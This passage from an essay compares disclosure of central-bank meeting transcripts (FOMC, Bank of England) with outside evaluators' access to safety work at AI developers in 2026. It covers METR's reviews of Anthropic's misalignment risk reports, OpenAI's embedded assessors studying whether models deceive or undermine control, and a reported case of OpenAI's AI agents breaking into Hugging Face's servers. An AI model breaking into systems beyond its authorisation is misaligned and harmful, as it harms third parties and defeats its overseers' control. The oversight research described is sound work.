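Warsh had not seen members hold pre-meetings to avoid the transcripts. But with 19 participants and about 60 staff in the room, some discussion inevitably happened elsewhere, and two or three members often talked in the hallway. Like Meyer, he had served only after the disclosure, so he could not say whether these conversations had become more common.

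Warsh also relied on Schonhardt-Bailey's book, which reports that members came to rely more on set-piece speeches, but that the timing does not fit the 1993 decision well. Schonhardt-Bailey went further in *Warsh review why too much transparency is a bad thing*, which came out the same day as his review, writing that publication had largely replaced free-flowing discussion with canned speeches. The book's more cautious account fits her interviews better, since most of the former participants who gave a view saw no harm in publication. Warsh disclosed that Schonhardt-Bailey's husband, Andrew Bailey, who had helped with the research, was then a deputy governor of the Bank.

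He warned against assuming that the MPC would react as the FOMC had. The MPC has nine members, four of them from outside the Bank, and only about 15 people attend its meetings. Its members are also much more willing to disagree in public. At least one member dissented at about half of its meetings up to 2014, and the governor had been outvoted nine times since 1997. Neither Greenspan nor his successor, Ben Bernanke, ever voted in the minority.

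### Free discussion on Wednesday, statements on Thursday

An MPC meeting took two days. On Wednesday afternoon, members discussed the economy topic by topic. On Thursday morning, each member explained which policy they favoured, and then they voted.

Warsh found the two days strikingly different, and described them using a distinction between inquiry and advocacy from two management scholars, David Garvin and Michael Roberto. In inquiry, people share what they know, test each other's assumptions and consider several answers, while in advocacy they select evidence for a position they already hold. On the tapes, Wednesday sounded like inquiry. Thursday sounded mostly like advocacy, with members trying to influence later decisions as much as the current one.

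He therefore recommended different rules for the two days. The Bank should publish transcripts of Thursday's meeting after five to ten years, along with the main staff papers. It should stop recording Wednesday's discussion, because members who expected a transcript might no longer think aloud. To make up for this, the minutes should cover Wednesday's debate in more detail.

Whether this rule protects live discussion depends on which part of the meeting members script, and that differs between committees. At the FOMC, members script their remarks in the economic round and speak more spontaneously in the policy round. The reverse was true at the MPC. A committee that copied the British rule, publishing what members say about interest rates and protecting what they say about the economy, could end up protecting prepared speeches and exposing live discussion.

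The unrecorded Wednesday session is also a pre-meeting, though it is official and every member attends. As in the model by Swank and colleagues, the public may then learn little from the recorded meeting that follows. Warsh's rule has this drawback, which the minutes are meant to reduce.

Warsh advised against extending the rule to the Bank's two other policy committees. One supervises individual banks and insurers, and its discussions are full of confidential information about them. The other, the Financial Policy Committee, looks for unlikely events that could damage the whole financial system. If its members do their job well, most of the disasters they discuss will never happen, so a transcript might confuse readers more than it helped them hold anyone to account. This limits Prat's argument for waiting until a decision's consequences are visible, because when a feared disaster does not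 happen, readers cannot easily tell whether the committee prevented it or was wrong to worry.

### Why eight years?

Warsh wanted members to feel free to change their minds when the evidence changed. If their earlier words came out while the Bank was still raising rates, for example, they might stick to what they had said. So he looked at how long economic cycles last. British business cycles had averaged about six years since 1955, and cycles in credit and asset prices about 13 years. He also noted that MPC members served about five years on average, and that a shorter lag before publication would make it easier to hold them to account while they still cared about their reputations.

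He acknowledged that there was no precise way to find the best lag. His figures suggest that five to ten years is a reasonable range, but they do not measure how members would behave at either end. The Bank of England (2014) accepted his recommendations and chose a lag of eight years, starting with the March 2015 meeting. From August 2015 it also published its minutes with its decision, instead of two weeks later.

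In practice the lag is between eight and nine years, because the Bank of England releases a whole year's transcripts each January. The first set, described in *2015 Monetary Policy Committee documentation* (Bank of England, 2024), covered 2015 and came out on 11 January 2024. The Bank removed only a few passages, such as information it had received in confidence. It has since released the transcripts for 2016 and 2017.

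### What the first transcripts contain

The Bank of England's *Transcript of the Monetary Policy Committee Meeting on Thursday 5 March 2015* covers the first meeting under the new rule and consists mostly of long statements. Mark Carney, the governor, called on members in turn, and each reviewed the economy and then announced their vote. They mentioned each other's points but rarely questioned them. Carney spoke last and responded more directly to what others had said.

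Several members referred to the previous day's unrecorded discussion. Ian McCafferty, for instance, agreed with a hypothesis that Minouche Shafik, a deputy governor, had "advanced yesterday" about recent moves in financial markets. The transcript gives her idea in a sentence but doesn't show how she argued for it or whether anyone objected.

At least one member, Shafik, had future readers in mind. She joked that when the transcripts came out, hindsight would make the discussion seem to benefit from "The Unexpected Virtue of Ignorance", the subtitle of a film that had just won an Oscar. But Warsh had heard the same formal style on the earlier tapes, so the formality of this meeting is not evidence that the new rule changed anything.

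The 2016 transcripts are livelier. After Britain voted to leave the European Union, Carney wanted to cut the interest rate from 0.5 percent to 0.1 or even 0.05 percent, according to Bloomberg's *Carney Sought Near-Zero Rates After Brexit, New Transcripts Show* (2025). Facing a possible five-to-four split that August, he accepted a cut to 0.25 percent to avoid a "much messier" outcome. He and Martin Weale, an external member, also debated what a split vote would signal to investors.

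So members could still disagree and bargain on the record, even though they knew the public would eventually read it. They also faced pressure to agree that had little to do with transcripts. Carney was worried about how investors would react to a split vote, which the Bank would announce the same day whether or not it ever published the transcript.

No published study appears to have measured whether the 2015 rule changed how MPC members deliberate. Measuring this would be much harder than for the FOMC. The Fed had kept 17 years of transcripts from before the disclosure, but the Bank erased its tapes, so researchers have no earlier transcripts to compare with the new ones. They could compare the minutes instead, but Warsh's recommendations changed those too. The members had also agreed to the new rule themselves, so it did not surprise them. If they moved part of their debate from Thursday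 to Wednesday, no recording would show it.

### Japan and the euro area

When Warsh surveyed large central banks in 2014, only the Fed and the Bank of Japan published transcripts. The Bank of Japan releases its transcripts after ten years. The European Central Bank (ECB) published no record of its discussions until 2015, when it began publishing accounts that summarise the arguments without saying who made them. Its internal minutes stay closed for 30 years.

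| Central bank | Record of the discussion | Are members named? | When the public can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | Minutes | Mostly not | After three weeks |
| Federal Reserve | Transcript of the whole meeting | Yes | After about five years |
| Bank of England | Minutes covering both days | Yes, for votes | With the decision |
| Bank of England | Transcript of the decision meeting only | Yes | After eight years |
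| Bank of Japan | Transcript | Yes | After ten years |
| European Central Bank | Account of the meeting | No | After about four weeks |

The ECB publishes the arguments quickly but in a way that makes it hard to judge any one member. That should weaken members' incentives both to prepare and to conform.

### Warsh at the Federal Reserve

Warsh became chairman of the Fed in May 2026 and quickly changed how it communicates. Rugaber (2026) reported in *Warsh's gamble* that the statement announcing the June interest-rate decision was 132 words, compared with 341 in April, and gave no hint of what the committee might do next. Warsh thinks financial markets have come to depend too much on such hints.

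These changes affect what the Fed tells markets on the day of a decision, but not what the staff record inside the meeting or when the public can read it. Most of the criticism Warsh has received is also about what the Fed tells markets, not about its records. Raw Story's *Silence by Trump's Fed chief risks rattling markets* (2026), summarising a New York Times article, quotes William English, a former Fed official, as saying that communication matters more when the gaps between decisions are longer. Donald Kohn, who spoke to Schonhardt-Bailey about the transcripts, argued this time for clearer signals to markets.

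In October, Warsh announced that the committee will still meet eight times in 2027, but one meeting will deal only with long-term strategy, without a vote on interest rates. He expects two such meetings in 2028. The Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026) records his explanation that the schedule affects "the nature and the quality of our deliberations". The strategy meetings will separate discussion from decision, as the MPC's Wednesday sessions do.

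He did not mention recordings, transcripts or the release lag in that statement, so it does not change the 1995 rule or show whether the Fed is reviewing it. If the rule still applies, the staff will transcribe the first strategy meeting and the Fed will release the transcript in early 2033.

Ellen Meade thinks Warsh may want to go further. In her May 2026 interview with Hays, she recalled Warsh saying he wanted meetings to be almost like a family feud, and pointed out that he had already made the arguments for an unrecorded first day in his advice to the Bank of England. He could propose that the FOMC stop recording its first day, or keep recording it but stop publishing the transcript. She expected he would need his colleagues' support, at least by a show of hands, and would have to consult Congress. She did not predict that he would do either, and she was not sure the meetings needed fixing.

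The evidence for such a change is weaker at the FOMC than at the MPC. Meade compared the MPC's first day to the FOMC's economic round, where Hansen and colleagues found signs of better preparation. They found evidence of conformity in the policy round, which would stay on the record. An unrecorded first day might therefore remove a benefit of disclosure and leave its main drawback. But if members read from scripts mainly because of the transcript, they might start talking to each other again if there were no transcript. No one can know which effect would be larger until a committee tries it.

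### Should the lag be shorter?

Those who want a shorter lag can argue that five years is too long to wait to hold officials to account. Many have left by then, and most have left by the time the Bank of England publishes its transcripts, after eight years. Before the Bank adopted its rule, City A.M.'s *Why you'll never see the Bank of England's meeting transcripts* suggested a five-year lag like the Fed's. It cited an allegation that some MPC members had struggled to follow their colleagues' arguments or stay awake in staff briefings. Warsh found no lack of preparation among the members he studied, but he thought transcripts could stop standards slipping in quieter times.

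A shorter lag would also matter more if the minutes, which come out within weeks, leave out a lot of disagreement. *GPT Deciphering Fedspeak* reports that the minutes closely reflect the transcripts, but Ortiz and Rodrigo found that the published record has included a smaller share of the committee's disagreement since 1993, although the pre-1993 documents they compared are shorter and of a different kind. Even accurate minutes rarely identify who said what.

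The argument against a shorter lag is that it would strengthen every effect of being read, including the bad ones. With the annual discount factor of 0.9 used earlier, damage to a member's reputation after eight years counts 43 percent as much as immediate damage, compared with 59 percent after five years and 73 percent after three. Cutting the Fed's lag from five years to three would increase both the pressure to conform and the incentive to prepare by about a quarter. This assumes that members discount distant readers in this way. If Vincent Reinhart was right that they turned to scripts after seeing their own draft transcripts within weeks, the length of the lag may make little difference.

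A more practical objection is political. Meade would not shorten the Fed's five-year delay, because members should not have to worry that their words will become part of a political process. Even the Bank of England's eight-year delay may not prevent that. When the Bank released its 2016 transcripts in January 2025, former governor Mark Carney was a contender to lead Canada's Liberal Party and succeed Justin Trudeau as prime minister.

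Meade also pointed out that individual MPC members answer to Parliament, while the FOMC answers to Congress as a committee. The case for publishing members' words while they are still in office is therefore stronger in Britain, even though Britain waits longer to publish them.

No study has compared how a committee behaves under two different publication lags, so the Fed and the Bank of England each chose a lag without such evidence. Comparing the two committees would not settle the question, because they differ in too many other ways. The FOMC studies show what happened when members went from expecting no readers to expecting some after five years, but not what would happen if the readers came after three.

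## Who can observe safety discussions inside AI developers in 2026

AI developers do not publish transcripts of their safety meetings, even after a delay like the Fed's five years. In the autumn of 2026, two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies and publish their findings. These evaluators have some of the access employees have, but they mostly examine AI models and the evidence about them. They see much less of how staff argue with each other than a reader of FOMC transcripts sees of how the committee's members do.

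### How evaluators got inside

Third-party evaluators used to test models mostly from outside the company, before release. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the research organisation GovAI, argues that the risks also depend on how developers use and govern their models internally. It recommends that assessments run continuously and that evaluators publish detailed reports at least every quarter.

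METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has tried a limited form of outside observation. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models. The access included raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers.

Pressure for more access grew after July, when OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In September Anthropic promised stronger outside assessment. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to his company's systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

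### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving a team from METR employee-like access. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that Anthropic could not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators would see that information and publish "evidence and reasoned conclusions" about the risks. Anthropic also works with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture, but METR has the most access and the strongest right to publish.

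Anthropic gave the six-member METR team company equipment and a place to work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can still require the team to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic cannot veto the team's reports. According to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, a Japanese news article by 春夏冬 (2026), the team can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. This access might let them read some internal discussions as they happen, but Anthropic does not appear to have promised them recordings or minutes of its meetings.

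### What METR's access produced

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show what outsiders can learn at different levels of access. Anthropic argues in its risk reports that the risk of catastrophe from its models is low. It publishes one version of each report and shows reviewers a fuller one.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed one section of the February report, on the risk that models could automate research and development. Anthropic shared some non-public material for the review. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mostly because of evidence that had appeared since the report, and it found the report's own evidence inadequate. That evidence included an internal survey about how people used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample and framing, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

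A second review came out on 20 October, five days after Anthropic's announcement, but under older terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of the August report and did not have employee-like access. They examined misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it but did neither. METR made minor changes after Anthropic's comments.

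Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low as of July 2026, but they attributed this mostly to the models' limited abilities rather than to safeguards or training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Access to a single internal document therefore changed their view of the safeguards, although the document did not show who at Anthropic had argued for which conclusion.

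METR had much deeper access for its next project, an estimate of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and examined internal data on test results, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR, which took no payment, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times.

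METR published its conclusions on 5 November, one week after the work ended, but readers cannot check most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether METR's findings depended on the redactions, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

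For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. The project began two months before the October announcement, so later reports may come out under narrower terms. Despite the redactions, METR publicly disagreed with the company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

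### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research (which studies whether models deceive their developers), Transluce (a nonprofit research lab) and Goodfire (a company that analyses what happens inside models). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out a separate scope for each.

Apollo Research has the broadest task. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) explains that six Apollo staff will spend four months inside OpenAI studying whether models try to undermine the company's control over them. OpenAI will show the staff selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results.

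Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest public account of one of these agreements. Transluce will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception. Its staff can see a few models, some of the internal tests, the documents in which OpenAI argues that a model is safe, and many "transcripts", which record what models did during training and testing, not what employees said to each other.

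The main arrangements at the two companies compare as follows:

| Assessor | What it can see | What becomes public | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, misalignment review | The internal version of one risk report | The whole review; Anthropic could have vetoed it | October 2026 |
| METR at Anthropic, research-speed assessment | Internal data, a private version of the risk report, interviews with staff | Conclusions, without most of the key evidence | November 2026 |
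| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models and training records, approved staff | Two reports, which OpenAI may ask to redact | During or after a four-month pilot |
| METR at OpenAI | Models and monitoring records from one training run | METR's findings, subject to redactions and delays | No date announced |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A few models, selected tests, safety documents | One report, on released models only | After a six-week pilot starting in December 2026 |
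| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models | Some findings; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience | As the work progresses |

OpenAI can affect the timing of publication as well as the content. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September the company published seven principles for outside assessors, including that a company should have time to fix problems before the findings come out. This kind of delay protects a system while the company repairs it, whereas the FOMC's five-year lag protects the people who spoke.

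### Talking to OpenAI's staff

An assessor who cannot attend meetings can still ask people what happened in them. One way OpenAI limits this is by restricting who may talk. NPR reports that Apollo Research can speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none of the four could read staff messages on OpenAI's internal Slack. She suggested that an employee who had no Slack access and could talk only to approved colleagues would hardly count as an employee. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, and that it expects to deepen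 these relationships over time.

The second limit restricts what assessors may repeat. Apollo Research cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. He welcomes the programme but argues that, as a whole, it falls short of what Altman promised in September.

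The confirmation rule may keep an assessor from publishing one employee's misunderstanding as a fact about the company, but it also makes disagreements hard to report. If an OpenAI engineer told Apollo Research that she had opposed a model's release and her manager had overruled her, Apollo Research could publish this only if OpenAI confirmed it or other evidence, such as a document, established it. An FOMC transcript would include such an objection whether or not the Fed wanted to confirm it.

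Transluce accepted a different restriction. It will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about such models. Its complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the company. How much this helps depends on what the committee does with the findings. Not For Private Gain (2026), a critical report on OpenAI's restructuring, says there are early signs that the nonprofit is not exercising the oversight it was meant to and may lack the staff and access to do so, though it also says that much of the relevant information is not public.

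Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot and will report what it requested and what OpenAI refused. It says its access is not "employee-like".

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Six weeks before OpenAI announced these agreements, it dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute over contact with outside evaluators. The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that they were dismissed for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. It later named them as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) quotes OpenAI's first statement, in which the company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

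The three fired researchers responded in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, which Chan (2026) describes in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* for the Associated Press. They accused the company of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak wrote separately that the company had told him he was fired because of how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody gave him any more detail. According to the letter, Balesni was working with other companies to keep it possible to monitor AI systems, and had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

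OpenAI disputed this account on 9 October, saying that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust. It has not said publicly what information the researchers shared, so outsiders cannot judge whether they broke a reasonable rule. Both sides could be partly right, since a person can break a confidentiality rule while trying to help a safety investigation.

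The researchers also wrote that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals, inside and outside the company, had chilled a culture in which staff spoke freely and disagreed openly about safety. The researchers were in a dispute with their former employer, and no one has published a survey or other measurement that could confirm their claim. The situation also differs from the 1993 disclosure, because OpenAI staff may be deterred by the risk of dismissal for telling outsiders too much rather than by the prospect of having their words read.

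### How developers describe their own decisions

The developers' published policies describe who makes safety decisions more clearly than how people argue about them. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate then decides, and the Safety and Security Committee can review the decision. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave such decisions to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, though Anthropic has since revised the policy.

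Later documents add some detail about procedure. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on how the company reviews models before using them internally, and another on changes to how it governs and reviews its risk reports. It also includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's AI model, of the misalignment assessment.

Neither company appears to have published a rule for recording objections, such as a requirement that a recommendation list who opposed it and why. The FOMC, even in its secretive years, always published dissenting votes with the names of those who cast them. If several members of OpenAI's advisory group opposed a release, the public would normally have no way of knowing.

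Staff who disagree can use complaint procedures instead. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* bans retaliation against employees who raise concerns, and since April 2024 they have been able to raise them anonymously through a 24-hour line. The policy also recognises their right to report to government agencies, but that right does not cover conversations with METR, which is a private organisation. A complaints line is meant for possible violations of law or policy, while most disagreements about safety are about how to interpret uncertain evidence.

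### What the law requires

Three American states have passed laws on the most advanced AI developers, but none of the main duties in these laws requires them to record who argued what.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers and requires an anonymous internal channel for their concerns. OpenAI publishes its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with the law. The document describes how the company assesses and reduces risks, including the organisational process, but does not record any particular discussion.

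New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires developers to publish frameworks. They will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The state will learn quickly that something went wrong, but the deadline won't show whether anyone inside the company had warned about it beforehand.

The Illinois law, SB 315, could bring outsiders closer to internal decisions. From 2028 it will require annual independent audits of large developers, the first state law to do so, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor checking whether a company followed its own safety procedures may well ask to see how it reached a decision. But auditors won't be able to examine minutes of safety meetings if the company doesn't keep any.

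## What the Federal Reserve findings predict for AI safety meetings

The FOMC studies describe one committee whose members learned that the public would eventually read nearly everything they said. AI developers have so far shown documents, data and models to a few evaluators and let them interview some staff. Because this access is different, the percentage changes after 1993 do not carry over directly. But the reasons for those changes may also apply at an AI developer, and if they do, each finding predicts a similar change there.

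### Five predictions

The predictions are about employees who decide whether a model is safe enough to use or release. A safety case is their written argument that it is.

| Prediction | Mechanism | Condition | Do AI developers meet it? | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written safety cases become better prepared | People work harder when outsiders can judge their work | Evaluators read closely and know who wrote what | Partly: they read closely, but often see only the company's name | Experts who don't know the dates rate later documents no higher than earlier ones |
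| Live debate contains fewer questions and interjections | A question can reveal ignorance, and people bring scripts | Evaluators can hear or read the debate | Rarely so far | People ask as many questions when an evaluator is present |
| Less established staff change most | Outsiders know less about them | Staff care what evaluators and future employers think | Probably | Newer and longer-serving staff change equally |
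| Some debate moves to unrecorded channels | Colleagues settle disagreements before outsiders see them | People can talk without leaving a record | Yes | Anonymous polls show that people change their minds in recorded meetings as often as before |
| People with known leanings move towards the middle | Going against a known leaning looks expert | Evaluators know the leanings and value balance | Unclear | Known supporters and opponents of launches stay as far apart as before |

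Evaluators already read safety documents closely enough to encourage better preparation. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists among its evidence a draft of an internal review of Anthropic's report and answers to more than two dozen questions. Employees who criticise a report internally therefore have reason to think an outsider may read their criticism.

But in Holmstrom's model, people work harder because outsiders can judge them individually, so a report under the company's name may motivate the managers responsible for it more than the researchers who contribute to it. Counting the statistics people cite would also be a poor way to test whether they prepared better. FOMC members cited many more numbers after the disclosure but spent no more of their time on data topics, and an AI model can now add figures to a document in seconds.

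The prediction about live debate matters only if evaluators can follow the debate, and Anthropic does not appear to have promised METR that access. But it encourages staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, a Ukrainian news article by Сизов (2026). If METR's researchers join working discussions on those terms, staff may start to choose their words more carefully there too.

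Staff have good reason to care what evaluators think of them, because people move between evaluators and developers. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the open letter Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote after OpenAI dismissed them, describes such careers. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, now one of OpenAI's outside assessors. Korbak had worked at Anthropic, and Wang had led a team at the UK government's AI Security Institute. In such a small field, an impressive or embarrassing remark could affect the speaker's next job.

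It is less certain that the most junior employees would change the most. The "newer" members in the FOMC studies were senior officials with long careers. Someone in a first job may have almost no reputation, and such people responded least in the earlier illustration of Holmstrom's formula. Junior staff may also defer to their managers so much already that an outside reader would change their behavior little. The largest change may come from people a few years into their careers.

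AI developers most clearly meet the condition for unrecorded debate, because their employees often share an office and, unlike FOMC members, face no open-meetings rules. Swank and colleagues point to the Dutch parliament, where politicians promise before elections to debate in the open but then settle many decisions behind closed doors. In their model, a private meeting does the most harm when it leaves out someone with useful information. At an AI developer, that person could be the only researcher who has found a problem.

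In the model by Iaryczower and colleagues, FOMC members hid their known biases to look competent. Similarly, a researcher known for opposing launches might support one for the same reason, and a colleague known for favouring them might object. This assumes that evaluators admire balance. If staff believe evaluators admire caution, people who see no problem may start to sound worried.

### How the two settings differ

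Even where a developer meets the condition, the effect could be larger or smaller than at the Fed. Six differences seem most important:

| | FOMC after 1993 | AI developers in 2026 | Likely effect on the predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | About five years | Weeks or months | Strengthens both preparation and conformity |
| Readers | Anyone | Evaluators under agreed terms, who publish part of what they learn | Less public embarrassment; effect of expert readers on conformity unknown |
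| Job security | Terms of 5 or 14 years | Employers can dismiss staff | Less candour with evaluators; effect inside meetings unknown |
| Timing of decisions | Eight regular meetings a year | Launches at irregular times | Unknown |
| Commercial and legal risk | Small | Large | More unrecorded debate and more guarded writing |
| Start of the new rule | A surprise | Announced in advance | A smaller visible change; eventual effect unknown |

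METR published its assessment of Anthropic's research speed less than three months after it started work there, Bot Mutiny reported, so a remark in an interview could quickly influence a public report. The Fed releases its transcripts after about five years. With the annual discount factor of 0.9 used earlier, a gain or loss of reputation counts 97 percent as much after three months as it would immediately, and 59 percent as much after five years. On that assumption, every reputational incentive would be about 65 percent stronger than at the Fed.

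Evaluators also judge people before anyone knows how a decision turned out. According to the theories of conformity, people are most tempted to agree with their colleagues at this stage, because outsiders have little else to judge them by. METR reports that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. An employee who interprets such evidence differently from everyone else can't expect events to show soon who was right.

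An evaluator is a more predictable reader than the public. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. Terms like these make it less likely that an employee's remark will reach a newspaper, but the evaluator can still form an opinion of the employee.

Evaluators are also more expert than most people who read FOMC transcripts. They can recognise a well-prepared argument, which should strengthen the incentive to prepare. They may also respect a good objection that nobody else supported, which would weaken the pressure to conform. But they can spot a foolish question more easily, so their expertise could either increase or reduce conformity overall.

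Agreed terms do not guarantee that readership will stay small. In late November 2026, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for the full version of METR's report on the company's research speed. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, saying the missing information could help competitors, but accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026) asked the same day for a confidential copy by 11 December.

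The exchange resembles Gonzalez's requests to the Fed in 1993, although Byrne is asking for a report, not a record of who said what. Employees who notice it may conclude that whatever they tell an evaluator could later reach a legislature, which would put them in a position more like that of FOMC members.

The effect of job security is harder to assess. A Fed governor's full term is 14 years, though most governors only finish someone else's term, and Reserve Bank presidents serve five-year terms. An AI developer's employees have no such protection. But their managers are often in the meeting, so they were already under pressure to agree even before any evaluator arrived. A manager may hesitate to punish someone for an objection that an outsider has read, while staff may fear that the objection will embarrass the company. The FOMC evidence cannot show which effect is stronger.

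The effect on conversations with evaluators is easier to predict. Korbak and colleagues wrote that if staff can be dismissed for conduct that was normal a month earlier, everyone at OpenAI must guess what is allowed. This is one side's account of a dispute, but staff who do not know the rules will probably tell evaluators less, whether or not the dismissals were justified.

Irregular launches could make employees more or less willing to voice doubts. An FOMC member who loses an argument can try again about six weeks later. A launch is harder to reverse than a change in interest rates, so an employee with doubts has more reason to speak up before it. But a deadline also makes an objection more disruptive for colleagues, and there is no second meeting at which people can change their minds.

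Commercial and legal risks are a clearer reason to expect guarded records. An FOMC member who questions a rate rise reveals no trade secrets, but an AI company employee who says "we never tested this" could help a competitor, a regulator or someone suing the company. Сизов quotes Anthropic as saying that it can require METR to redact information in narrow categories, such as customer data, model architectures and confidential communications with lawyers. An employee who wants to keep a discussion out of a published report might therefore invite a lawyer to it, even if METR could still learn what happened.

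The Fed's disclosure surprised most members, but staff at AI developers usually hear about outside access before it begins and can change their habits early. If they do, a study that starts on the day the evaluators arrive will underestimate the change.

### An imagined launch review

The average changes in the FOMC's policy round show what the second prediction could mean in practice. This is an illustration and not a forecast. Imagine ten people who meet to decide whether to release a model. Before outsiders have access, each speaks as much as the average FOMC member did in the policy round before November 1993. The figures in Hansen and colleagues imply about 308 words, 6.3 statements, 1.4 questions and 4.2 numbers per person. After the access begins, the review changes by the same percentages as the policy round did:

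| Whole meeting | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 3,080 | 4,000 |
| Statements | 63 | 53 |
| Words per statement | 49 | 75 |
| Questions | 14 | 10 |
| Numbers cited | 42 | 60 |

At 150 words a minute, the discussion grows from about 21 minutes to 27. If the company does not allow the extra six minutes, participants can make only about 41 statements of the new length, a third fewer than before.

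The harm depends on which four questions disappear, and counting questions cannot show that. The meeting loses nothing if all four are requests to repeat a figure that is already in the papers, but it may lose the most useful moment of the discussion if one of them is whether anyone has tested the model without its safeguards.

The averages also do not imply that the ten people would agree with each other more. The 2018 study found no rise in agreement across the FOMC as a whole. And if something other than disclosure caused part of the changes in the policy round, applying all of those changes to a launch review overstates the effect of disclosure.

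### What silence tells a reviewer

If people become less willing to object, a meeting without objections is weaker evidence that a model is safe. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 20 percent of launches involve a serious concern that at least one participant could raise. Someone voices that concern 60 percent of the time. When there is no such concern, someone still objects 10 percent of the time. Now suppose that outside access lowers the chance that someone voices a real concern from 60 to 40 percent.

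| Out of 100 launch reviews | 60% of real concerns voiced | 40% of real concerns voiced |
|---|---|---|
| Real concern, someone objects | 12 | 8 |
| Real concern, nobody objects | 8 | 12 |
| No real concern, someone objects | 8 | 8 |
| No real concern, nobody objects | 72 | 72 |
| Chance of a real concern when nobody objects | 8 ÷ 80 = 10% | 12 ÷ 84 = 14% |

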